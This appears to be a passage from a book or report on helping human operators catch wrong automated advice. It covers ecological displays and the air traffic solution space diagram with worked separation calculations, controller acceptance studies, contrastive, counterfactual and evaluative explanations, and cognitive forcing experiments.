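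Researchers can test whether people learn a system's limits by making it fail under known conditions. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) describes an experiment in which an AI gave bad suggestions in a fixed, predictable set of circumstances. Participants received information about the environment, explanations or neither. The researchers wanted to know whether participants noticed the inaccurate suggestions and could tell when the AI would give them. Knowing when the system fails lets people be suspicious at the right time, whereas those who know only that it sometimes fails may distrust everything it recommends.

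To support that kind of judgment, a warning should name the condition and the part of the decision that depends on it. Bhaskara describes researcher Joseph Lyons's example of a robot that locates possible emergency zones by combining satellite images with ground sensor readings. An operator who knows this and learns that someone has tampered with the ground sensors has a specific reason to take over. Chen and colleagues describe an infantry squad robot whose display marks missing information, such as the signal strength along a planned route, so that a soldier can supply or confirm it.

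When a car enters fog, its driver-assistance system could display "low confidence" or "visibility 150 metres, tested down to 400, may not detect stopped vehicles". The driver can check the longer message by looking through the windscreen, and it gives them a reason to slow down even if the road ahead looks clear.

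## Drawing the decision against its safety limits

A fog warning gives a driver one limit to compare with the view through the windscreen. Some displays draw the limits on every available action and show the computer's proposal among those actions. The operator can then see whether the proposal is safe without knowing how the computer reached it. Engineers call this ecological interface design.

### Limits that apply to every decision

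Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) set out the theory for process plants in *Ecological Interface Design*, and were mainly concerned with events that nobody had foreseen. Operators have experience of familiar events, and designers provide procedures or automatic responses for the rare events they expect. In an unforeseen event, operators have to improvise. Researchers at Denmark's Risø laboratory had reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, and found that the errors behind them arose in such situations.

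Designers commonly pick a set of possible faults and display what an operator needs to diagnose each one. That method cannot cover a fault nobody thought of. Vicente and Rasmussen proposed displaying the system's constraints instead, meaning the relationships that hold as long as everything works. If 10 litres a second flow into a tank and 6 flow out, the tank should gain 4 litres a second. If it gains only 1, there may be a leak or a bad sensor. The operator can see that something is wrong even if no designer anticipated the fault.

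To find the constraints, designers describe the system at several levels, from its purpose, through flows of mass and energy, down to the position of each component. Moving up a level explains why something is there, and moving down explains how it works. The levels help explain automated advice because an instruction such as "turn right 10 degrees" is at a low level and its purpose, keeping two aircraft apart, is at the top. An ecological display draws the connection between the two.

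The word "ecological" comes from a branch of psychology that studies animals together with their surroundings. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, trace the idea to the "field of safe travel", the area of road ahead that a car can enter without hitting anything. Drivers can see this area and steer within it. Pilots in cloud and controllers at a radar screen can't see the equivalent area, so a display has to draw it for them.

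Unlike displays based on the three-level transparency model, which describe the agent, an ecological display describes the situation, so it would look the same if the advice came from a colleague.

### The solution space diagram

At cruising altitude, air traffic controllers usually have to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. (All miles below are nautical.) A conflict is a pair of aircraft that will break both limits if nobody intervenes. The solution space diagram, developed at Delft University of Technology, shows a controller which headings and speeds would avoid a conflict.

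When the controller selects an aircraft, the diagram appears around it. Direction from the centre represents heading, and distance from the centre represents speed. Two rings mark the slowest and fastest speeds the aircraft can fly, so every point between them is a combination of heading and speed that the controller could order. A line runs from the centre to the aircraft's current heading and speed.

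Each nearby aircraft adds a coloured, roughly triangular zone of combinations of heading and speed that would lead to a conflict. To construct the zone for aircraft B on the diagram of aircraft A, software draws a circle with a 5-mile radius around B and two lines from A that just touch it. If A's motion relative to B points between those lines, A will enter the circle. Because the controller orders A's actual motion rather than its motion relative to B, the software shifts the zone by B's velocity. The tip of the zone then lies at B's heading and speed, and any order for A that falls inside the zone is unsafe.

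If the computer recommends a new heading, the diagram can show it as a second line. The controller only has to see whether the line ends in a coloured zone.

### Checking a turn of 10 degrees

Suppose aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B north at the same altitude. Both fly at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute, and are 40 miles from where their paths cross. They will collide in five minutes. The computer advises the controller to turn A 10 degrees to the right so it passes behind B.

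To check this, put the crossing point at the origin, with east as the first coordinate and north as the second. A is at (−40, 0) and B at (0, −40). After a right turn by an angle t, A's velocity is 480(cos t, −sin t). B's is (0, 480). Subtracting one from the other gives A's motion relative to B:

480(cos t, −1 − sin t), with a speed of 480√(2 + 2 sin t).

From A's point of view, B now stands still at a distance of (40, −40), and A moves past it in a straight line. The miss distance is the shortest distance from B to that line. The standard formula for the distance from a point to a line gives

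miss distance = 40(1 + sin t − cos t) / √(2 + 2 sin t).

Because the two speeds are equal, this simplifies to 40√2 × sin(t/2).

| Right turn by A | Miss distance |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0 miles |
| 10° | 4.9 miles |
| 15° | 7.4 miles |
| 20° | 9.8 miles |
| 30° | 14.6 miles |

The diagram shows that the 10-degree turn is unsafe and the 20-degree turn is safe, because only the 10-degree line ends inside the coloured zone. A controller could not easily tell this from the advisory or from an account of the computer's reasoning. The advisory, "Turn A right 10 degrees to pass behind B", names the correct aircraft and a sensible direction, and a list of influential inputs would rightly include B's position and speed.

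The 10-degree line is close to the edge, though, because the smallest safe turn is 10.1 degrees. A thick line or a coarse screen could hide the difference. Designers can solve this by drawing the zone with a margin. Drawing it for 7 miles instead of 5 moves the edge to 14.2 degrees, which puts the bad advisory plainly inside. A second colour for the outer 2 miles would let the controller distinguish a turn that breaks the rule from one that only comes close.

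The diagram also shows other ways to avoid the conflict. A left turn of 20 degrees gives the same 9.8 miles, with A passing in front of B. Slowing A to 400 knots gives 5.1 miles, but aircraft at high altitude can fly only within a narrow range of speeds. A may not be able to fly that slowly, in which case the point for 400 knots lies outside the rings.

As the aircraft approach each other, the zone widens and the smallest safe turn grows.

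| Time before A turns | Distance to crossing point | Smallest safe turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 40 miles | 10.1° |
| 1 minute | 32 miles | 12.7° |
| 2 minutes | 24 miles | 16.9° |
| 3 minutes | 16 miles | 25.5° |
| 4 minutes | 8 miles | 52.5° |

The good advisory also expires, since a 20-degree turn keeps the aircraft 5 miles apart only if A makes it within about two minutes and 27 seconds. In practice the controller has less time, because the formula treats the turn as instant but the pilot needs time to respond. The controller can see the time running out as the edge of the zone moves towards the advised line.

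### What the diagram cannot show

The calculation assumes that B flies straight on. Suppose A makes the 20-degree turn that the diagram showed as safe, and a minute later B turns left by 20 degrees towards the next point on its route. The aircraft will now pass only 2.3 miles apart. The diagram will show this conflict only once B has changed course, about three minutes before the closest approach.

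A controller who knows B's route can reject the turn or delay B. This works only if the controller knows that the diagram ignores planned routes. Designers could add planned turns to the calculation, but a pilot may still turn unexpectedly to avoid a storm.

Van Paassen and colleagues observe that designers of such displays have generally chosen one span of time to support. A display for avoiding mountains covers the next few seconds and includes the time an aircraft needs to pull up. A display for planning a whole route can ignore that delay. The solution space diagram suits the next few minutes, when a straight line is often a fair prediction of an aircraft's path.

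Wrong data are harder to notice than a missing plan. Suppose B's reported position is 5 miles behind its true one, and the computer advises turning A left 15 degrees. The diagram shows a miss distance of 7.4 miles, but the true distance is 3.4 miles because B will reach the crossing point sooner than the computer calculated. The advisory and the diagram agree because they use the same wrong position.

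If the radar symbol comes from a separate sensor, the controller can compare it with the zone. But the true and reported positions of B differ in direction by only about 4 degrees when seen from A. Highlighting the aircraft that belongs to each zone could help, as could an automatic alert when two sources give different positions for the same aircraft.

This form of the diagram also covers only the horizontal plane, so it cannot show that a climb of 1,000 feet would solve the conflict without a turn, or that another aircraft is about to descend into the area.

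### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The main experiments with controllers examined whether they accept good advice. Researchers had noticed that controllers often resist automation, and suspected this was because it solves problems differently than controllers do. A European project called MUFASA tested this by giving controllers their own solutions back. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the study.

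Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand, using a simpler version of the diagram that showed safe and unsafe headings at the current speed. The researchers rotated the map and renamed the entry and exit points, so that the same conflict returned four times without anyone recognising it. Two weeks later the controllers worked through 16 scenarios with what they believed was automated advice. Half of the advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different solution to the same conflict.

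Controllers accepted 75.0 per cent of the advisories that copied their own earlier solutions and 56.6 per cent of those that copied a colleague's. They took an average of 4.9 seconds to respond to copies of their own solutions and 5.9 seconds to respond to copies of a colleague's.

The researchers also tested both positions described at the start, the gate and the switch. In some scenarios an advisory lapsed after 15 seconds unless the controller approved it, and in others it took effect unless the controller rejected it. The choice of default made no detectable difference. Most controllers answered long before the 15 seconds ran out, so the default rarely applied.

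Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of advisories in heavy traffic, against 57.0 per cent in light traffic. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure may not have evaluated the advice fully. That would be worrying in a real control room, since heavy traffic also leaves less time to recover from a bad turn.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for reasons why controllers might reject their own solutions. They had 14 Swedish controllers each solve a right-angled conflict, much like the one between A and B, four times. Seven consistently sent the aircraft they were steering behind the other one, four consistently sent it in front, and three chose each option twice. Controllers were less consistent about details such as which aircraft to turn. A replay of one earlier solution may therefore not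 match what the same controller would choose today.

Nine of the 14 participants were trainees, who received advice with either the simpler diagram or the full one with triangles. They found the full diagram more cluttered but thought it made the reasons for a solution easier to understand. Which diagram they saw made no difference to how often they accepted the advice. The other five participants, all experienced controllers, accepted 19 of 20 advisories. Some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with, and one said there was "no reason to distrust" it.

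That controller had a point, because the researchers in both studies had told participants that every advisory would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. Controllers who rejected an advisory were therefore expressing a preference, not catching an error. The results provide some evidence about the rate of needless overrides, but none about how many wrong advisories the controllers would have stopped.

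### Showing the computer's variables

Besides showing the problem, an ecological display can show the quantities behind the computer's advice more or less openly. *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* (2019) compared two levels of openness with 16 participants. One group saw the variables the automation used to produce its advice, while the other could infer them from the display. Both groups could preview an advisory alongside their own solution.

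The two groups did not differ significantly in how many advisories they accepted, or in workload or frustration. The group that saw the variables received more short-term collision alerts and left the automation active for longer. With so few participants, these differences might reflect the individuals more than the display, but they don't support the idea that showing more variables makes traffic safer. Neither group made full use of the preview, which helps only operators who take the time to compare the two solutions.

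### MAHALO

The largest of these studies, part of the European project MAHALO, varied the advice and the display together. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes the study. Thirty-four controllers took part, but the researchers had to discard the data from two, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading whenever it found a conflict. The agent gave three kinds of advice: personal advice based on the controller's own habits, group advice based on the habits of all the controllers, and optimal advice, which used neither and was meant to be safe with little deviation from the route. Each kind appeared with three displays: a line showing the proposed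 heading, the line with the solution space diagram, or the line and diagram with a text that included the intended separation. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two conflicts. They could accept a proposal or change it, for example by a few degrees. Only the Swedish version had a button to reject a proposal.

The kind of advice affected the results, but differently in each conflict.

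| Conflict | Acceptance | Understanding | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° crossing | Controllers mostly took optimal advice as given and nudged the rest | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Italy, 134° crossing | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68° crossing | Controllers mostly took personal advice as given, and often changed group and optimal advice | Group advice appeared hardest to understand | Faster for personal than for group advice |
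| Sweden, 134° crossing | Controllers mostly took personal and group advice as given, and often changed optimal advice | Optimal advice appeared hardest to understand | No significant difference |

The display had no significant overall effect on any measure. Where there was a trend, more information made controllers' responses less favourable. In the second Italian conflict, for instance, agreement with group advice rose as the display showed more information, while agreement with personal and optimal advice fell.

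A likely explanation, according to Westin and colleagues, is that controllers differ in how much space they prefer to leave between aircraft. In Italy the optimal advice aimed for a separation of 6.6 or 7.7 miles, and in Sweden for more than 10. In the conflict between A and B, a turn of about 13 degrees would give 6.6 miles, and one of about 22 degrees would give 10.7. Both turns are safe, but a controller who likes a wide margin will want to enlarge the first, and one who dislikes long detours will want to reduce the second. The diagram and the text showed the intended separation, so controllers could compare it with their own preference. Those who preferred a similar separation tended to respond as well or better with a fuller display, and the others tended to respond worse.

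The advice was also less personal than planned because the researchers had too little data to train a separate model for each controller. They instead constructed it from patterns in six solutions to each conflict, and most controllers had varied their choices even across those six.

Westin and colleagues conclude that designers should judge a display by whether it helps operators make an informed decision, since operators who understand the advice better may rightly accept it less often. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) turned the project's results into guidelines. They report that controllers liked the diagram because it put the advice in the context of the traffic problem. They suggest that when time is short, it may be enough to show the separation that the advice would produce. For the 10-degree turn, that would mean displaying "4.9 miles",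 which any controller would recognise as too little.

They also conclude that controllers do not need transparency as long as the system does the right thing. This may be true of whether controllers accept the system, but it cannot guide the design of a safety check, because the operator is there in case the system does the wrong thing.

### Does familiar advice hide errors?

Researchers call advice that matches an operator's own way of solving problems "strategically conformal". *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reviews 16 papers and concludes that such advice generally raises acceptance. It describes a study by Guleria and colleagues in which controllers liked personalized advice best, a compromise between personalized and efficient advice almost as much, and purely efficient advice least.

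Higher acceptance would save work, because a controller who rejects an advisory has to evaluate it and still solve the conflict. Fewer needless overrides would also make each remaining override a better sign that the advisory was wrong. In the earlier cost example, overriding was worthwhile only if the operator was more than 3.8 times as likely to reject a wrong decision as a right one. A controller who rejects 43.4 per cent of right advisories, the rate for colleagues' solutions in MUFASA, could not reach that ratio even by catching every error. At 25 per cent, the rate for controllers' own solutions, catching more than 95 per cent of errors would be enough.

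These figures overstate the harm of rejection in air traffic control, where a controller can usually replace one safe turn with another and do little harm. But they show why it matters whether personalisation also lowers the rejection of wrong advice, which the acceptance studies leave open. If it lowers only the rejection of right advice, from 43 to 25 per cent, it is a clear improvement. If the rejection of wrong advice also falls by 18 points, 18 more of every 100 wrong advisories will be accepted. MUFASA and MAHALO cannot distinguish these outcomes because neither was designed to give controllers advisories that would fail.

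A system that learns from a controller also learns that controller's mistakes. If a controller habitually underestimates how far A has to turn in a right-angled conflict, a personal model may recommend 10 degrees, and the same controller, who has to check the advice, will think it looks right. Advice from an independent source would differ from the controller's first idea and so prompt a second look. Westin warns in the thesis that personalised systems can affect trust regardless of how reliable they are. According to the 2025 survey, air traffic researchers have hardly considered whether advice designed for high acceptance might become too persuasive.

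Personalisation might also make some errors easier to catch. If a system normally proposes what the controller would have done, a strange proposal such as turning the wrong aircraft stands out, as the extreme doses did in the simulated ward. Personalisation would not help the controller notice a familiar turn that is a few degrees too small.

The solution space diagram offers some protection here because its zones do not depend on anyone's habits, so it would show the 10-degree turn as unsafe however natural the turn seemed. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend a similar division, in which the system looks for the best solution, adapts it to the controller's preferences where feasible and appropriate, and explains any departure from them. They consider separation distance the preference most suitable for adjustment. A designer could let each controller set a preferred margin of, say, 7 or 10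 miles, while the display keeps the 5-mile limit fixed for everyone.

It is also unclear what happens to controllers who learn to rely on the diagram. *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control* reports an experiment in which 16 students trained either with an ecological display or by instruction, then worked with a conventional radar screen. Overall, the two groups performed about equally well. Students who had trained with the ecological display seemed to reflect more critically, which occasionally helped them solve unfamiliar conflicts but also delayed their actions, a greater drawback when controllers have one minute to act rather than five.

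### When controllers say they want an explanation

Most of this research assumed that controllers want explanations. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight licensed controllers from four countries whether they do. Earlier trials had given reason to doubt it. In two, controllers preferred advice without an explanation, and in a third, they complained that the factors shown as influencing a predicted take-off delay had little operational relevance.

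In interviews lasting two to three and a half hours, the controllers imagined managing a busy sector in which an AI system had detected a conflict and proposed a solution. For each of 11 goals, such as checking safety or writing a report, they said whether they would need an explanation.

| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
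| Learning from the AI | 6 of 8 |
| Finding out why two similar conflicts got different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 of 8 |

When they agreed with the advice, all but one said they would not need an explanation, and the exception wanted it only on request. They were split on whether an explanation would help when they disagreed. Some thought it could reveal something they had missed and change their minds. Others saw no use for one once they had decided to reject the advice, or did not want to spend time on the computer's reasons.

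The controllers ranked ensuring safety as the most important of the 11 goals, and reports and conversations with supervisors as the least important, although the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. So the goals for which almost everyone wanted an explanation were the ones they ranked lowest. A report also has a different reader and no time window, so an explanation that suits it may be far too long for a controller with a conflict on the screen.

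For live traffic, the controllers asked for short messages they could switch on and off. One suggested a "Why?" button that would show text or highlight the relevant aircraft. Another wanted an easy way to see what would happen if they accepted an advisory, which is close to what the solution space diagram shows.

These are eight people's opinions about an imaginary system, and people do not always know which display will help them. The doctors who preferred written reasons to heat maps caught fewer errors with the written reasons. The answers about agreement also show that a "Why?" button is not enough. A controller who thinks a 10-degree turn will resolve the conflict between A and B agrees with the bad advisory, so has no reason to press the button. The screen has to show the separation of 4.9 miles, or the line ending in the coloured zone, before anyone asks. The longer explanation of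 why the computer chose A over B, or a turn over a change of speed, can wait until the controller wants it.

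## Alternatives, counter-evidence and questions back to the system

An air traffic controller who asks why the system recommends turning aircraft A instead of aircraft B already has an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers this kind of question by comparing the recommended action with the alternative, so an operator who rejects the recommendation has already considered another option.

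People seem to ask for such comparisons without prompting. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people the output of a planner, software that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The participants asked 168 questions, about 90 per cent of which concerned a particular choice in the plan and an alternative to it. Most often, in 75 questions, they asked why the plan included a certain action at all.

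Questioners often don't name the alternative they have in mind. Krarup and colleagues retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and said that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner probably wanted to know why he robbed at all. "Why turn A?" is ambiguous in the same way. The controller may be thinking of turning B, slowing A or leaving both alone, so the display should let the controller pick the alternative.

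### Forcing the alternative into the plan

In the method of Krarup and colleagues, the user asks a question and the software turns it into a constraint. The software adds the constraint to its description of the problem, plans again, and shows the old and new plans together so that the user can compare them.

In one warehouse example, a robot called Jerry carries a pallet around a ring of six shelves, and the user questions its move from shelf 4 to shelf 5. If the software forbids that move, Jerry can reach its destination only by going the other way around the ring, which takes 16 units of time instead of 9.

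A constraint can only remove plans from consideration, so the best remaining plan cannot be better than the best plan overall. If the plan made under the constraint is better than the original by the same measure, the original was not the best available and the operator has caught an error. This can happen because planners often stop at a workable plan without finding the best one. If the planner finds no plan, the alternative may be impossible, or the planner may have run out of time or memory.

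Suppose an automated planner proposes to fly a drone with medical supplies over a ridge to a clinic. The operator expected the drone to take the longer but sheltered route along the river, and asks why the planner didn't choose it. If the wind forces the drone to turn back, the delivery will be 30 minutes late.

| | Over the ridge (proposed) | Along the river (operator's alternative) |
|---|---|---|
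| Flight time | 14 min | 18 min |
| Chance of turning back | 10% | 1% |
| Average delay from turning back | 3 min | 0.3 min |
| Average delivery time | 17 min | 18.3 min |

The ridge is 1.3 minutes faster on average, but ten times as likely to cause a long delay. An operator who knows that the patient can wait 20 minutes but not 40 should choose the river. The planner minimised the average time when the operator needed to avoid the worst case, so its goal was wrong even if every figure in the table is right.

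Both columns of the comparison come from the same planner, so if its wind estimate is wrong, the comparison is wrong too. The operator also has to express the alternative in terms the planner can represent. A planner with no data on crowds cannot account for a crowd on the riverbank, although the operator can forbid that stretch of the route.

### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

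A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, usually the smallest, that would have led to a different decision. Suppose the forecast wind over the ridge is 20 knots, and each extra knot adds two percentage points to the drone's chance of turning back. At 22 knots, the average delivery time over the ridge is 18.2 minutes, still slightly shorter than along the river. At 23 knots it is 18.8 minutes, and the planner would switch to the river route. The explanation would read: "With a wind of 23 knots instead of 20, the drone would follow the river."

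An operator who has just heard a report of 25 knots can use this at once, because the input is close to the value at which the decision changes and the operator has a second source for it.

The smallest change that would alter the decision may also involve an input other than the faulty one. If the battery gauge is stuck at 80 per cent when the true charge is 40, the explanation will still be about the wind. The display can reduce this problem by showing, for each input, the value at which the decision would change.

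| Input | Value used | Decision changes at | Usual error of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind over the ridge | 20 knots | 23 knots | 5 knots |
| Battery charge | 80% | 55% | 3 points |
| Weight of the cargo | 2.0 kg | 3.5 kg | 0.1 kg |

The wind reading is the only input whose ordinary inaccuracy could reverse the decision, so the operator should check it first. A stuck gauge can be wrong by any amount, and the operator can't rule that out from the table. But the table does show that a rough second reading of the battery is enough, because any charge well above 55 per cent leaves the decision unchanged if the other inputs are right.

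*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) presents a system that lets the user choose which inputs a counterfactual may change and ask follow-up "What if?" questions. A nurse who doubts a blood-pressure sensor could use such a system to enter a reading from another device and see whether the decision changes. Sokol and Flach demonstrated the system to technical and lay audiences, but these demonstrations do not measure whether operators catch more errors.

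### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that contrastive explanations are a form of persuasion. They give reasons for the recommended option and against the others, but not reasons why another option might be right. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the system doesn't have to recommend anything. It helps the person narrow down the options, then supplies evidence for and against whichever one the person wants to consider.

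In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The system highlights the three most likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the display lists the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it.

Miller's proposal for evaluative AI draws on research into how experts decide. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Those who quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person has time to explore. He concedes that people may ignore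 the evidence just as they ignore explanations.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea using a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of x for h = log [P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false)]

Evidence has a positive weight if it supports the hypothesis h and a negative weight if it counts against it. If the pieces of evidence are independent, their weights add up. Suppose the odds that an alarm means a leak are 1 to 3. The tank level is falling, which is four times as likely with a leak as without one, and a floor sensor reports no water, which is half as likely with a leak. The weights are 1.39 and −0.69, and their sum, 0.69, doubles the odds to 2 to 3, a probability of 40 per cent. An operator who sees the separate weights, rather than only the final probability, and knows that the floor sensor is broken can drop the second item, which changes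 the odds to 4 to 3, or 57 per cent.

In the experiment, 302 members of the public judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of them. One group saw its recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw only that evidence. The third saw evidence for and against all three prices, also without a recommendation.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
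|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the hidden recommendation | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% |

Hiding the recommendation made people disagree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. People shown evidence on every option were better at telling when the model was wrong. By the formula used earlier, these averages imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 for them, compared with 0.3 for people shown the recommendation and 0.1 for people shown only its evidence. Each group took about 18 minutes in total. People shown evidence on every option still agreed with more than half of the model's errors. In a companion study that asked people to explain their choices, the evidence for one house pointed firmly to a medium price when the true price was high, and everyone who saw evidence on all the options chose medium.

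*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the experiment, 375 people in five groups estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. People in the evaluative group could press two buttons to see the evidence for and against. Their estimates were the least accurate of the five groups, including the group with no AI, although the differences were not statistically significant. They took 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. Only 63 per cent of the evaluative group opened both sides of the evidence every time.

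The two designs differ in ways that could explain the results. Le and colleagues put the evidence on the screen, while Kornowicz showed it only when people asked. With only two possible answers, evidence against one is also evidence for the other, so the evaluative display could add little to an ordinary list of feature scores. The model in Kornowicz's experiment was also not much better than the people it helped. Neither experiment tested trained operators. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies the method to images of skin lesions, but Kornowicz notes that nobody had tested it with users.

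Miller asked an audience of more than 100 whether they would rather have a friend who tells them the right answer or one who criticises their own ideas, and only three chose the first. Kornowicz's participants had this kind of criticism available, but over a third did not consult it fully.

### Systems that argue against the plan

An operator may also disagree with the evidence. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes handling such disagreements with computational argumentation. The software represents options and evidence as points in a network, connected by "supports" and "attacks" links. Each point has an initial weight between 0 and 1. The software calculates an option's final strength from its initial weight and the strength of the arguments for and against it.

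Under one simple rule, an option starts at 0.5 and moves toward 1 if its support is stronger than the attacks on it, or toward 0 if the attacks are stronger. The difference between support and attack is the fraction of that distance it moves. Suppose "shorter" supports the ridge route with a strength of 0.6 and "wind may rise" attacks it with 0.4. The difference is 0.2, so the ridge moves a fifth of the way to 1 and scores 0.6. The river's advantages and disadvantages cancel out, so it stays at 0.5. An operator who has just seen the wind rise can increase the attack to 0.9. The ridge then drops to 0.35, and the river ranks first.

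The operator has challenged a specific premise and can see its effect on the ranking. But the weights are judgments, and a small change in them might reverse a close ranking. Yin and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing calculation methods prevent this. Their position paper works through a medical illustration but reports no experiment.

*Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025) presents a prototype for people who supervise drones on emergency missions. It uses a language model in three roles, as a Safety Controller, an Ethical Governor concerned with matters such as privacy, and a Regulatory Auditor. When something significant changes, such as the wind, the software prompts the model to identify which of the three concerns are affected. It then prompts the model for advice on each affected concern, supplying the relevant standards, and condenses the answers for the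 operator. For example, a rising wind might produce a warning from the Safety Controller alone.

Hernandez and Cleland-Huang refined the system on 15 scenarios and then evaluated it on three new ones. In one, a drone had five minutes of battery left and could land only on a neighbour's lawn, and all three advocates responded. The Safety Controller advised the operator to hurry the delivery or land safely, so the operator still had to choose between the two. In another case the advocates disagreed: the Ethical Governor favoured switching the cameras off, while the Regulatory Auditor favoured continuing to record. Such a conflict can alert an operator to a dilemma, but someone still has to resolve it before the battery runs out.

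No operators took part in the evaluation, and Hernandez and Cleland-Huang write that they cannot yet claim the system is useful to operators. The advocates also use the same mission data, so they may all agree even when a battery reading is wrong.

### Deciding before the advice appears

Designers can make people think before they see the advice, instead of adding counter-arguments. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

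*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of presenting a simulated AI's advice, with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates. The AI's advice was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants had to decide before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and others had to press a button to get it. The table shows how often participants picked the correct ingredient to replace.

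| | All meals | Meals with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the advice was wrong, and its three versions did not differ significantly. People still did far worse on those meals than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have led to fewer correct answers when the advice was good. The averages imply that people were right on about 72 per cent of the meals with good advice when they saw it at once, and about 67 per cent with forcing.

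That small loss matters more as the advice improves. If only 5 per cent of the advice were wrong and these rates stayed the same, forcing would prevent about one error in every 100 decisions and cause nearly five. The harm prevented would roughly equal the harm caused if a missed error did five times as much harm as a needless override. This rough calculation suggests reserving forcing for cases in which an error is unusually likely or harmful.

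Forcing also reduces users' goodwill. Participants rated the systems that used it as more complex, and they tended to do worst on wrong advice with the designs they liked and trusted most. Forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants who enjoy such work least.

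A more selective approach is to slow people down only when they seem too trusting. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users whose trust in the AI exceeded 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could answer. The wait reduced over-reliance and improved their final decisions. In a control room, the system would first need a measure of how much the operator trusts it.

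Experts may hold on to their first answer too firmly. Le and colleagues cite two studies of radiologists, one of them *Who Goes First?* (2022), as evidence that experts who decide first use AI advice less, even when the AI is more accurate. The physicians in the simulated ward also chose a dose first. They stopped most of the unsafe recommendations, but also stopped 29 per cent of the safe ones.

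*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared showing physicians the AI's opinion first with having them give their own first, using 70 physicians working on difficult diagnoses. The AI listed where its assessment agreed with the physician's and where it differed, and commented on both. The AI-first group scored 85 per cent and the physician-first group scored 82 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Both did better than physicians with conventional resources, who scored 75 per cent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group did significantly better than the physician-first group, by 8.9 percentage points. These are scores for whole cases, so they don't show which order led physicians to catch more of the AI's mistakes.

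The second opinion may also have been less independent than intended. The AI was instructed to analyse the case first, but it received the physician's answers along with the case, and judging by the transcripts, those answers appear to have influenced its analysis. Designers can avoid this by having the system record its answer before it receives the operator's.

### Seconds, minutes and preparation

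Most of these methods take more time than a Patriot crew had. A 30-second wait would use half of a one-minute window. The times below are those the experiments measured or imposed.

| Method | Time | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One-line comparison with an alternative, already on the screen | Not measured, little to read | Seconds |
| Switching value for one input | Not measured, little to read | Seconds, with a second reading at hand |
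| Forced pause | 10 to 30 seconds | Windows of several minutes |
| Evidence for and against each option | About 50 to 90 seconds for a simple case | Minutes |
| Own diagnosis, then comparison with the AI's | About 11 minutes | Long decisions |
| Replanning around the operator's alternative, or editing an argument network | Depends on the problem | Minutes, or preparation |

Operators can do some of this work before the time window opens. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied this with 32 airline pilots who had to choose an airport for an emergency diversion in a flight simulator. One group had only a table of nearby airports. A second also received recommendations once the emergency began. A third received no recommendations, but during normal flight the system marked possible problems at each airport, such as a wet runway. A fourth received both these hints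 and the recommendations.

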